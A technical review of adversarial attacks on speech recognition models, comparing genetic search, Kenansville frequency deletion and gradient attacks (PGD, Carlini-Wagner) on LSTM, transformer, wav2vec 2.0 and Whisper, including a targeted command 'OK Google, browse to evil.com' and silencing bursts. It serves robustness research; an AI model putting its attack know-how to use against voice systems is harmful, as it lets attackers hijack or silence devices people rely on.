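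$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

where p is the error rate, n the number of words, m the number of words per clip and ρ the correlation between errors in the same clip. Olivier and Raj did not publish results clip by clip, so ρ has to be assumed. With m = 20, a value of 0.1 multiplies the standard error by 1.7 and a value of 0.2 multiplies it by 2.2.

On those assumptions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 to 4 points for the LSTM models and about 2.5 to 3.5 for the wav2vec 2.0 models. For the difference between two models, it is roughly 5 points. The 12-point gap between the LSTM encoder-decoder and the large wav2vec 2.0 model is far larger than that. The 5-point gap between the LSTM with CTC and the 960-hour base model is borderline, and the gap of less than 2 points between that base model and the transformer with CTC could easily be due to chance.

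The true margins may be narrower. If every model received the same 100 clips, a difficult clip would raise all the scores together, and its effect would partly cancel out of the differences. Other uncertainties widen the margins. A genetic search depends on random numbers, and Olivier and Raj give one figure per model without any measure of spread. The seven models are also not fully separate, since two pairs share an encoder.

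The clean error rates are slightly uncertain because the paper does not state whether they come from the 100 attacked clips or from the whole test set, and the two can differ. Pizarro and colleagues measured one English LSTM at 5.37% on 100 short clips and 4.24% on all 2,620, and an Italian one at 15.65% on 100 clips and 17.78% on 12,444. An error of one or two points in a baseline would not close the gap between the LSTM models and the two most resistant wav2vec 2.0 models, but it could change the order of models with similar results.

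### The genetic attack in four languages

Pizarro and colleagues ran the genetic attack again for DistriBlock, a detector of attacked audio that they first published in 2023. They used Olivier and Raj's released code, so any flaw in it would affect both sets of results. The models and the speech were partly new. They attacked LSTM, transformer and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers in English, Italian, German and Mandarin, using 100 clips of at most five seconds for each model. When training the recognisers, they had added noise to some of the audio, cut out stretches of it, dropped frequency bands and slightly changed its speed.

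The next table gives their results after 1,000 and 2,000 generations. "Clips with an error" is the percentage of clips whose transcript had at least one mistake. Segmental SNR is an average over short frames, so a quiet pause counts as much as a loud vowel, and it is usually lower than the SNR of the whole clip. The last column compares the highest peaks of the speech and the perturbation, as Carlini and Wagner did, and its value was the same at both points.

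| Recogniser | Clean WER (%) | WER after 1,000 / 2,000 (%) | Clips with an error: clean, then 1,000 / 2,000 (%) | Segmental SNR, 1,000 / 2,000 (dB) | Peak difference (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 15.65 | 39.9 / 41.6 | 52, then 81 / 83 | 3.67 / 3.04 | 35.13 |
| LSTM, English | 5.37 | 22.9 / 24.5 | 31, then 86 / 85 | 6.58 / 6.49 | 33.59 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 4.23 | 20.7 / 23.8 | 24, then 79 / 83 | 7.00 / 6.63 | 33.59 |
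| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 4.37 | 36.6 / 36.2 | 28, then 94 / 94 | 6.21 / 6.24 | 23.74 |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 8.65 | 28.4 / 30.7 | 33, then 76 / 78 | 2.44 / 1.72 | 33.39 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 4.79 | 44.1 / 44.1 | 29, then 96 / 96 | 4.36 / 4.36 | 23.74 |
| Transformer, English, with language model | 3.10 | 15.9 / 17.8 | 20, then 74 / 77 | 9.16 / 8.79 | 33.59 |

The English results agree well with Olivier and Raj's earlier ones. After 2,000 generations, the word error rate had risen by 19 points for the plain LSTM, compared with 20 for their LSTM encoder-decoder, and by 15 points for the transformer, compared with 17.5 for theirs. The transformer's rise was smaller than the LSTM's partly because the search added less noise to its clips, by 2 to 3 dB of segmental SNR, although the cap was the same.

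The results in other languages make it harder to claim that wav2vec 2.0 resists the genetic attack. The error rate rose by 22 points for the German model and 32 for the Mandarin model, both more than for the English LSTM. Louder noise may explain much of the Mandarin result. The peak difference was 10 dB smaller for Mandarin than for English, so the perturbation was about three times as large relative to the speech peaks. A fixed cap would have this effect if the Mandarin recordings were quieter. However, the segmental figures for the Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 model and the English LSTM are almost equal, so whether the noise was louder depends on the measure.

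Mandarin WER is also a different quantity. Pizarro and colleagues evidently counted each Mandarin character as a word, since the detection results they report by both word and character errors are identical throughout for Mandarin. A two-character word with one wrong character would then count as half wrong instead of wholly wrong. Within Mandarin, the transformer did even worse than wav2vec 2.0, with its WER rising by 39 points on the same clips.

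Pizarro and colleagues concluded that the number of iterations made no significant difference. Doubling the number of generations added at most 3.1 points, for the English LSTM with a language model, and nothing for the Mandarin transformer. The attack was therefore not weak simply because it needed a little more time, but these results don't show what a better search could do with the same queries.

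Here too, an attack looks far stronger when every imperfect transcript counts as a success than when it is measured by WER. For the English transformer, the share of clips with at least one error rose from 20% to 77%, while the WER rose by 15 points.

A comparison with ordinary noise suggests that the search contributes to the damage. Pizarro and colleagues mixed recorded background noise and room echo into the same clips, which raised the error rate to only 8.46% for the English LSTM and 8.49% for the Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 model. The genetic attack did more harm on all seven models, although by segmental SNR the background noise was louder on six of them. This control is imperfect because background noise tends to be strongest at low frequencies, while a genetic attack adds something closer to hiss, which can cover quiet consonants. The right control would be random noise under the same cap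 without any selection, and neither team reports one.

The DistriBlock paper also has two small inconsistencies in its figures. Pizarro and colleagues write that they chose 1,000 generations for their main results, but their main table contains the values that the appendix lists for 2,000. The table's caption gives the reference as each model's own transcript of the clean audio, whereas the appendix gives the true transcript for identical numbers. The true transcript is more plausible, because a very mild attack would change few of a model's own words, yet the error rates under the mildest Kenansville setting are all slightly above the models' ordinary error rates against the true transcript.

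### Kenansville on DeepSpeech2

Olivier and Raj ran the Kenansville attack on the entire clean test set. At SNRs above 20 dB, it did not significantly raise the WER of any of the seven models. They plotted the results as curves, without a table of values, and dismissed the lower SNRs because a listener can easily detect the distortion.

Published Kenansville figures for DeepSpeech2 come from a separate project, Armory, a software testbed for attacks and defences that served a research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, an undated page of results from version 0.13.3, reports tests on 1,000 clips. DeepSpeech2's WER was 10% on clean speech, and Kenansville raised it to 11% at 30 dB and 27% at 20 dB, with no visible effect at 40 dB. Quiet Kenansville attacks were therefore also weak against this older recurrent recogniser. A gradient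 attack listed on the same page raised WER to 33% at 40 dB.

Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual-based deep-learning denoiser as a defense against adversarial attacks on ASR systems*, tested Armory's DeepSpeech model on the clean LibriSpeech test set, going down to 10 dB. They call the model DeepSpeech but cite the DeepSpeech2 paper for it. They also tried two defences, MP3 compression and a neural network that removes noise from the audio. All figures in the table are WERs in percent.

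| SNR | Armory, no defence | Armory, with defence | Sreeram and colleagues, no defence | Same, MP3 | Same, denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 13 | 9.92 | 13.08 | 10.03 |
| 40 dB | 10 | 13 | – | – | – |
| 30 dB | 11 | 17 | 11.35 | 17.08 | 10.82 |
| 25 dB | – | – | 14.81 | 22.74 | 12.59 |
| 20 dB | 27 | 36 | 27.69 | 36.22 | 19.93 |
| 15 dB | – | – | 56.53 | 62.59 | 42.04 |
| 10 dB | – | – | 83.38 | 85.19 | 71.31 |

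The two sets agree so closely that Armory's unnamed defence was almost certainly MP3 compression, which made matters worse at every level.

DeepSpeech2's 27% at 20 dB is not directly comparable with the 25% that Olivier and Raj found for an LSTM at the same SNR, because one attack adds noise and the other deletes frequencies. Matching the SNR equalises the energy of the two perturbations but not their effect on speech, so the similar figures don't show that old and new recurrent models are equally vulnerable.

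Comparing Armory's Kenansville results with Olivier and Raj's requires care, even though the attack is the same. Armory used 1,000 clips, while Olivier and Raj used the full set. The two projects also used different software, and DeepSpeech2 made two or three times as many mistakes as most of the newer models before any attack. Between 20 and 15 dB, DeepSpeech2 lost nearly 6 points per decibel, so a 2 dB difference in how the two programs define the threshold can shift the result by more than 10 points.

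### How much deletion newer models tolerate

The best available comparison with DeepSpeech2 comes from the same 2023 study, in which Pizarro and colleagues ran Kenansville at nominal SNRs of 25, 15 and 10 dB. The attack deletes waves that hold about 0.3% of the clip's energy at 25 dB, about 3% at 15 dB and 10% at 10 dB.

| Recogniser | Clean WER (%) | WER at 25 / 15 / 10 (%) | Clips with an error at 25 / 15 / 10 (%) | Segmental SNR (dB) | Peak difference (dB) |
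|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 15.65 | 21.01 / 46.38 / 73.19 | 63 / 83 / 95 | 7.94 / −1.37 / −6.10 | 20.48 / 10.58 / 6.32 |
| LSTM, English | 5.37 | 7.33 / 20.95 / 49.85 | 42 / 65 / 85 | 15.38 / 6.06 / 1.32 | 23.28 / 12.42 / 7.40 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 4.23 | 5.26 / 19.92 / 49.33 | 29 / 56 / 78 | 15.38 / 6.06 / 1.32 | 23.28 / 12.42 / 7.40 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 4.37 | 5.13 / 22.04 / 62.41 | 35 / 69 / 99 | 20.43 / 11.12 / 6.18 | 21.28 / 10.80 / 6.33 |
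| wav2vec 2.0, German | 8.65 | 10.62 / 26.71 / 49.32 | 35 / 67 / 86 | 7.83 / −1.22 / −5.73 | 22.83 / 11.93 / 6.89 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 4.79 | 8.49 / 43.99 / 73.84 | 38 / 88 / 98 | 20.43 / 11.12 / 6.18 | 21.28 / 10.80 / 6.33 |
| Transformer, English, with language model | 3.10 | 4.02 / 13.73 / 40.66 | 24 / 46 / 72 | 15.38 / 6.06 / 1.32 | 23.28 / 12.42 / 7.40 |

Models that share a set of recordings have identical loudness figures, because at a fixed setting Kenansville deletes the same waves whatever the recogniser.

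At 25, most of the damage is too small to measure well. Judging by the published percentages, the English clips contained 969 words, and the English transformer's errors rose from 30 to 39. The Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 model's errors rose from 52 to 61 in what appear to be 1,189 characters. At 15, the Mandarin model's WER was 22%, and at 10 it was 62%. The attack still works on newer recognisers, but it has to delete more.

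The English LSTM results allow an estimate of how much more, because both Pizarro and colleagues and Sreeram and colleagues used clean LibriSpeech recordings. Each row of the table below pairs a rise for the newer model with one for DeepSpeech2 at an SNR 5 dB higher, where about a third as much energy was deleted.

| English LSTM (2023) | WER rise (points) | DeepSpeech2 (2021) | WER rise (points) |
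|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | 2.0 | 30 dB | 1.4 |
| 15 dB | 15.6 | 20 dB | 17.8 |
| 10 dB | 44.5 | 15 dB | 46.6 |

The pairs match well. An attacker would have to delete roughly three times as much energy from the newer model's input to do the same harm. The factor is slightly higher for the English transformer, whose word error rate rose by 0.9, 10.6 and 37.6 points. The estimate assumes that two programs apply the same threshold, and Pizarro and colleagues used only short clips. Still, the consistent 5 dB difference is more informative than the observation that Kenansville has little effect above 20 dB, since DeepSpeech2 looks nearly as secure as its successors in that range.

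The newer model is also recurrent, so the improvement over DeepSpeech2 did not require a transformer or self-supervised pre-training. Pizarro and colleagues dropped frequency bands from some of their training audio, which resembles a crude version of the attack. This may have helped, but they did not train a model without the dropped bands to check.

A language model also didn't offer much protection. At 10, the English LSTM with a language model scored 49.33% and the plain LSTM 49.85%, a difference of five words. The two models also split words using different vocabularies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the language model's effect, but a large benefit would have been visible.

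Whether 15 or 10 dB is a realistic setting depends on what the attacker wants. Sreeram and colleagues considered an attack at 10 dB highly unlikely in practice because a listener would almost certainly notice it. That objection holds for an attacker who wants to hide a command from the owner of a voice assistant. But the dissident for whom Abdullah and colleagues designed Kenansville can accept a poor line as long as the other party understands the words. Both settings are below Olivier and Raj's 20 dB limit. Olivier and Raj, Sreeram and colleagues, and Pizarro and colleagues did not test how well people understand speech with weak components deleted at 15 or 10 dB, so we don't know whether the settings that damage newer recognisers also make the speech unintelligible to people.

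### Undoing the deletions

Part of the damage from Kenansville can be reversed, so it is not purely a loss of information. At 20 dB, the denoiser of Sreeram and colleagues cut DeepSpeech2's WER from 27.7% to 19.9%, removing more than 40% of the rise, with practically no effect on clean speech. They had further trained an existing denoiser on a measure of how different two recordings sound to people, but the off-the-shelf version achieved most of the benefit, cutting WER to 21.7%. Both versions had learned from recordings with noise added rather than frequencies removed.

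*Attacks as Defenses* (2022) reports a simpler remedy, which is to add faint Gaussian noise to the audio. The noise spreads power evenly over the frequencies that Kenansville emptied and lets the recogniser produce the correct text again. The study had tested Kenansville on four popular recognisers to see whether it could protect audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It concluded that Kenansville was unsuitable for this purpose, because an opponent who knows how the attack works can add the noise.

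If faint noise can restore the transcript, the deleted components cannot all have carried information that the recogniser needed. Some of the harm must come from the gaps themselves, which ordinary recordings do not contain. This qualifies the original hypothesis that recognisers rely on parts of the speech signal that people can do without. It also means that a recogniser trained on imperfect audio might withstand mild deletions without a deliberate defence. At 10 dB, denoising left most of the damage unrepaired, and DeepSpeech2 still got 71% of words wrong.

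### Whisper and later models

Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of either the genetic attack or Kenansville on Whisper's large model or a later recogniser. The numbers above are therefore the most recent for these two attacks, and none involves a model trained on hundreds of thousands of hours. Armory's page has a heading for HuBERT, another recogniser with self-supervised pre-training, but the only text under it is "Coming soon".

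Newer studies have mostly used other attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a 2025 student poster by Parveez, compared wav2vec 2.0 with the base English version of Whisper on 113 LibriSpeech clips. It used two standard gradient attacks and a third that disguises the perturbation as reverberation, and found Whisper more vulnerable. That ranking can't be assumed to hold for gradient-free attacks, since models that resist one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another.

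The closest recent relative of the genetic attack is a baseline that Wilbrand Peña and colleagues built in July 2026 to show the advantage of their own method. It used an evolutionary search to mix recordings with Gaussian noise, with populations of 100 and at most 100 generations. Using only transcripts, the search tried to change the meaningful words while keeping the audio close to the original. They tested it on Whisper tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, with 100 synthesised sentences.

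The baseline changed 99% of the transcripts, using an average of about 7,000 queries and six minutes per sentence. Any change counted as a success, and the search had no fixed limit on loudness. Ten listeners rated the technical quality of a sample of the results at 1.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 4.92 for the unaltered speech. They rated how coherent and meaningful the spoken content was at 1.33, against 4.01. So in most cases the search had ruined the sentence for people as well as for the recogniser. After about 20 generations, it made little further progress in finding audio that met both goals.

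Olivier and Raj similarly found in 2022 that noise limited to 20 dB left most of the transcript intact. The 2026 search had no such limit, but it could break the transcript of even a small Whisper model only by making the speech hard to understand. The two results can't be compared directly because there is no WER for Whisper tiny at a fixed SNR. Whisper's large model, with about forty times as many parameters, might behave differently.

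## Why gradients succeed where blind search fails

The recognisers least affected by the genetic attack are still vulnerable to small perturbations. Olivier and Raj ran a gradient attack on the same seven models, and it made the transformers and all three wav2vec 2.0 models output a sentence the attacker chose on every clip. The average SNR was 32 to 40 dB, so the perturbations were between a quarter and a tenth of the size of the genetic attack's. The task was also harder, because the genetic attack was untargeted.

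### Two ways to follow a gradient

With the target's weights, an attacker can compute the derivative of the loss for every sample in a clip at a few times the cost of one transcription. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses these derivatives to climb. In its untargeted form, it repeatedly moves the audio a short way in the direction that most increases the loss on the true transcript. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the size limit ε, the program shrinks it back to the limit:

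$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x_k + \eta\, \frac{\nabla L(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla L(x_k, y)\|_2}\right)$$

Here η is the step size and Π the shrinking step.

The Carlini-Wagner attack penalises the size of the perturbation instead. For a target text t, it minimises

$$c\, L(f(x+\delta),\, t) + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

where c sets how much the target matters compared with quietness. Olivier and Raj's version also caps how far any sample can move. The cap starts high and tightens as the attack achieves its goal, so the search continues towards quieter solutions. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), a study of attacks on a model that rates speech quality, credits penalised attacks of this kind with higher success rates and less distortion than attacks with a fixed limit.

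Olivier and Raj ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 5,000 steps on each of 100 clips. For each clip, they used whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the true transcript. Since the attack was targeted, a low WER in the table means success.

| Recogniser | Clips with the exact target (%) | WER against the target (%) | Average SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66 | 16.98 | 14 |
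| LSTM, CTC | 91 | 4.63 | 23 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Transformer, CTC | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 100 | 0 | 35 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 100 | 0 | 35 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 100 | 0 | 32 |

The LSTM models were the most vulnerable to the genetic attack but the most robust to this one. The ranking of recognisers under one attack can therefore be nearly the reverse of their ranking under another.

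### Whisper and later gradient attacks

Whisper copes well with noisy recordings, and Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it also copes with deliberate perturbations. They attacked all nine Whisper models then available and, for comparison, a SpeechBrain transformer trained on LibriSpeech. They ran an untargeted PGD attack for 200 steps on each of 75 clips. They also used a targeted attack, a modified Carlini-Wagner, to try to get 17 clips transcribed as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The table shows results for the SpeechBrain model and the five multilingual versions of Whisper.

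| Recogniser | Clean WER (%) | WER, white noise at 0 dB (%) | WER, PGD at 35 / 40 dB (%) | Exact target (%) | SNR of targeted attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | 2.4 | 89.1 | 75.9 / 63.2 | 100 | 37 |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8 | 93.2 | 103 / 96.1 | 82.3 | 36.6 |
| Whisper base | 3.4 | 77.9 | 90.3 / 80.4 | 76.5 | 35.1 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 75.4 / 61.5 | 52.9 | 32.0 |
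| Whisper medium | 1.5 | 36.5 | 49.5 / 38.9 | 64.7 | 29.5 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 45.3 / 34.1 | 82.4 | 26.6 |

At 40 dB, PGD raised the WER of the largest model by 32.5 points. That is more than the genetic attack achieved on any of Olivier and Raj's seven models with perturbations ten times as large.

The paper's summary gives the perturbations a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 to 45 dB. That is right for the English-only models, which average between 38.7 and 41.3 dB for the targeted attack, but the larger multilingual models needed louder perturbations. The medium and large models average below 30 dB, the minimum Olivier and Raj say they required to count an attack as successful. The success rates are also rough because they are based on 17 clips, and the lowest, 52.9%, represents nine of them.

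Multilingual Whisper is also vulnerable through its language detection, which runs before transcription. Thirty steps of PGD at 45 dB made the medium model detect the wrong language, and its WER on Armenian and Lithuanian then exceeded 100%. Olivier and Raj also trained a single perturbation on 70 sentences and added it to other recordings. At almost 40 dB, it raised WER by 20 to 40 points in all seven languages they tried.

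Gradient attacks on Whisper have continued to work since then. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) trained a 0.64-second burst of sound that an attacker can add to the start of any recording to make Whisper end the transcript before outputting a word. On 250 test clips from TED talks, the burst silenced the English-only tiny model 93% of the time and the English-only small model 94%. Another test in the paper gave 80% for the tiny model, and Wong and Shen warn that they ran most experiments only once. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that PGD raised the WER of Whisper small on LibriSpeech from 4.75% to 61%. Two variants that add momentum between steps raised it to 78% and 79%, and an earlier silencing attack raised it to 99.5%.

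All these attacks alter a digital file. Making one work through a loudspeaker is much harder, even for an attacker with the model's weights. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) optimised a targeted perturbation across more than 700 simulated rooms at once. The best version produced the exact target in four of ten playbacks, compared with none without the room simulation, but it took 11.5 hours to compute and was still audible as noise.

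### Eighty thousand directions

A five-second clip is a list of d = 80,000 numbers. A perturbation is therefore a direction in a space with 80,000 dimensions, together with a size. If the perturbation δ is small, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx g \cdot \delta = \|g\|\,\|\delta\| \cos\theta$$

where g is the gradient and θ the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. A gradient attack makes the angle zero, which gives the largest possible increase for that size.

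A random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Its squared cosines with 80,000 mutually perpendicular axes must add up to 1, so on average each is 1/d, and a typical cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{80{,}000}} \approx \frac{1}{283}$$

Random noise must therefore be about 283 times as large as a gradient step to change the loss by the same amount, a gap of 49 dB (20 log₁₀ 283). And half of all random directions lower the loss instead of raising it.

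The genetic attack limits the change to each sample rather than the total size of the perturbation, but this makes little difference to the gradient's advantage. Under such a limit, the best step changes every sample by the full amount allowed, in the direction of its derivative's sign. If the derivatives follow a normal distribution, this beats random signs by a factor of about 0.8√d, where d is the number of samples. Here that factor is 226, or 47 dB.

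*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a similar result about decisions. If the boundaries between classes are flat and the input has d dimensions, the smallest perturbation in a random direction that changes a classifier's answer is about √d times larger than the smallest in any direction. The result still holds, up to a constant, when the boundaries curve only slightly. A speech recogniser outputs a sentence instead of one label, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy.

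The Whisper results allow a rough check of the 49 dB gap that the formula predicts. White noise at 0 dB, which is as large as the speech itself, did about the same damage to the medium and large models as PGD did at 40 dB, so the measured gap is about 40 dB. Exact agreement would be surprising, because the formula assumes small perturbations and noise at 0 dB is not small.

### What queries can recover

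An attacker with score access can measure the slope of the loss in any one direction v by submitting the clip, submitting it again with a small nudge along v, and dividing the change in loss by the size of the nudge. The result is approximately g · v, a single number, where g is the gradient and has 80,000 components.

After T independent measurements, the attacker knows the part of the gradient that lies within the T directions tried. If the directions are random, that part holds on average T/d of the gradient's squared length. The best estimate therefore has a cosine with the true gradient of about

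$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2{,}000}{80{,}000}} \approx 0.16$$

for 2,000 measurements. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, proved that the standard way of making this estimate, least squares, is optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand.

A step along this estimate raises the loss by only 16% as much as a full gradient step of the same size. To make up the difference, the attacker needs a perturbation about six times as large, or 16 dB louder. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem gives the same factor, √(d/m), for an attacker who finds the best perturbation within m random dimensions. In tests on four image classifiers, with m as low as a hundredth of d, the average perturbation size was within 10% of the prediction.

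In principle, 2,000 well-used measurements could cut the handicap from 49 decibels to 16, so the number of dimensions cannot fully explain the genetic attack's poor results. Much of the weakness must come from how the attack uses its queries.

Suppose an attacker tries 100 random directions. Keeping only the best one gives about 2.5 times the effect of a typical random direction, a gain of 8 dB. Weighting every direction by its measured slope and adding them gives 10 times the effect, or 20 dB, from the same queries. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) sets out both rules. Gradient-estimating attacks multiply each trial direction by the measured change in loss, while random search only checks whether the loss improved. The genetic attack lies between the two, as it favours fitter parents and mixes their noise but does not identify which samples caused an improvement.

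With a population of 100, which Taori and colleagues used, 2,000 generations would take 200,000 queries, more than twice as many as an attacker would need to measure the entire gradient of a five-second clip. An attacker who sees only the transcript gets even less information, because most small changes to the audio leave the text unchanged.

Work on images shows that blind search can succeed even when d is large. The images that Ilyas and colleagues attacked had 268,203 numbers each, over three times as many as the speech clip. An existing gradient-estimating attack fooled the classifier on 78% of them, using an average of 1,735 queries per success. One reason is that an attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. When Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the others at random, a single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of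 images.

Attackers also know something about the gradient in advance, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives and the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Ilyas and colleagues used both facts to raise the success rate to 95% and cut the average to 1,117 queries. These numbers don't carry over directly to speech, where an attacker who wants a high WER must cause errors in many words instead of changing one label.

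### Tolerance of random noise

The number of dimensions helps explain why blind search is weaker than gradient-based search, but it can't explain why the same blind search would do less damage to a newer model. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples whether the attacker submits it to DeepSpeech2 or to wav2vec 2.0.

Blind search may fail partly because modern recognisers tolerate random noise well. The search starts with random noise and makes it somewhat more effective. If random noise must be very loud to disturb a recogniser, the improved noise may still have to be loud. A gradient attack has such a large advantage over random noise that it can succeed with quiet noise whether or not the recogniser has this tolerance.

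As a hypothetical example, suppose model A starts to make errors when random noise lowers the signal-to-noise ratio to 10 dB, and model B only at 0 dB. Suppose also that the search makes the noise 12 dB more effective, while the gradient step makes it 49 dB more effective.

| Errors begin at | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 dB | 0 dB |
| Blind search, worth 12 dB | 22 dB | 12 dB |
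| Gradient step, worth 49 dB | 59 dB | 49 dB |

If the attacker must stay at 20 dB or quieter, the search breaks model A and fails on model B. The gradient attack breaks both at levels that nobody would hear. A researcher who tried only the search would conclude that B was secure. (Twelve decibels is a factor of four, roughly what an attacker would gain by keeping the best of 17,000 random directions.)

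This is an idealisation, because it assumes that each method is worth the same number of decibels on every model. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, set out the geometry behind it. They pictured the inputs that a model gets wrong as everything on the far side of a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each number causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean input to the nearest error is

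$$D = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Their example is a small image of 3,072 numbers. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original. If the model gets 1% of these copies wrong, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer.

For an input of 80,000 numbers, the same formula puts the smallest perturbation that causes an error 42 dB below noise that causes errors 1% of the time, and 49 dB below noise that causes them 16% of the time. Under this model, if a recogniser tolerates 10 dB more noise, a gradient attack must also be 10 dB louder, which matters little if the perturbation remains inaudible.

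Ford and colleagues found that most images in their tests lay close to the predicted relationship. Training on noisy images made classifiers much more tolerant of noise and moderately harder to attack. A handwritten-digit classifier was an exception, as it had become more resistant to small perturbations but no better at handling noise.

They also used a theorem that does not assume a flat boundary. For any model, the median distance from a noisy input to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) when μ is below one half. So if a model makes errors in noise, at least half of the noisy inputs must lie within that distance of an error. But a recogniser that handles noise well may still have errors very close to its inputs.

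Whisper seems to be such a case. Whisper small and the SpeechBrain transformer have similar clean error rates, but white noise at 0 dB raised WER to 52% for Whisper and 89% for the transformer. Under PGD at 40 dB, their WERs were close, at 61.5% and 63.2%. If a gradient step helped the attacker equally on both models, Whisper's tolerance of noise should have kept its WER lower here too. The fixed 49 dB in the example is therefore wrong for real recognisers, although the error favours the gradient attacker.

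Noise tolerance can give some protection if the defender adds noise on purpose. When Olivier and Raj added Gaussian noise to all audio before passing it to Whisper base, the WER under PGD at 35 dB fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the WER on unattacked speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%.

The part of the explanation about blind search is still a conjecture. If it is right, the genetic attack should, for instance, do much less damage to Whisper small than to the SpeechBrain transformer. A proper test would run both the genetic attack and white noise at several levels on the same models, which neither Olivier and Raj nor Pizarro and colleagues report doing.

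### When the gradient misleads

A gradient attack can also fail on a model that is easy to fool. Gradient masking means that a model lacks gradients that are useful to an attacker, even though errors may lie close to its inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced it to three causes in defences for image classifiers:

- a step such as rounding, which has no usable derivative
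- random changes to the input or the network, which make each gradient different
- very deep computation, in which gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at a machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which deprives an attacker of useful gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. If a step in the defence had no useful derivative, the attacks ran that step normally but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

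Gradient-free attacks are useful for detecting gradient masking. An attacker with the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. If a gradient-free attack succeeds where a gradient attack fails, the gradient attack was a faulty test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends comparing the two on individual inputs as well as on average, and calls better results from the gradient-free attack strong evidence of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applied this idea to image classifiers, using a gradient-free attack called SPSA as the benchmark that white-box attacks should beat.

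Accuracy in random noise is another way to check for gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several image defences already known to work by masking gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

The Carlini-Wagner attack was strong and the genetic attack was weak against the same transformer, which by this standard is the result expected from a sound evaluation. If both had failed, the result would have been harder to interpret, because some defences also defeat gradient-free algorithms.

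The LSTM results are less clear. The Carlini-Wagner attack forced the target on only 66% of clips for the LSTM encoder-decoder, with loud perturbations, and the genetic attack did more damage to this model than to any other. This is not the reversal that signals masking, because only the Carlini-Wagner attack was targeted. Olivier and Raj found LSTMs easier to break than transformers with the untargeted PGD attack, so the LSTMs' gradients were evidently useful there. They had no explanation for the difference between the two gradient attacks. Recurrent layers alone are unlikely to be the reason, because Carlini and Wagner had forced every target on DeepSpeech, which is also recurrent.

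Olivier and Raj suspected gradient masking in the encoder-decoder models, which are deeper than the CTC models and lost less accuracy to PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded on every clip for the transformer version, so PGD results alone would have made that model look safer than it was.

An attack's success also depends on its settings. Olivier and Raj kept most settings the same for all seven models, which makes the models easier to compare but may leave an attack poorly tuned to some of them. The unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack worked poorly on Whisper, where the first word fragment of the transcript was especially hard to change. They improved the attack by doubling that fragment's weight in the loss, and all the targeted Whisper results come from this modified version.

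## Size, architecture, pre-training and data: which change matters

Newer recognisers are larger than older ones, most use transformer layers, and many are pre-trained on unlabelled speech. Any of these changes could explain why the genetic attack does less damage to them, and the amount of transcribed speech in training might matter too. Nobody appears to have trained a set of recognisers that differ in one respect at a time and then run a gradient-free attack on all of them. The nearest substitute is to compare the most similar pairs among the seven models that Olivier and Raj attacked in 2022.

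### Pairs of nearly matched models

A negative difference means that the genetic attack did less damage after the change. The differences come from the unrounded error rates.

| Change | Pair | WER rise (points) | Difference | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | wav2vec 2.0, base to large, 960 hours | 13.1 to 8.2 | −4.9 | Nothing reported |
| Layers | LSTM to transformer, CTC | 18.1 to 14.8 | −3.4 | Possibly size |
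| Layers | LSTM to transformer, attention decoding | 20.5 to 17.5 | −3.0 | Possibly size |
| Decoding | CTC to attention, LSTM encoder | 18.1 to 20.5 | +2.4 | The loss that guides the search |
| Decoding | CTC to attention, transformer encoder | 14.8 to 17.5 | +2.7 | The loss that guides the search |
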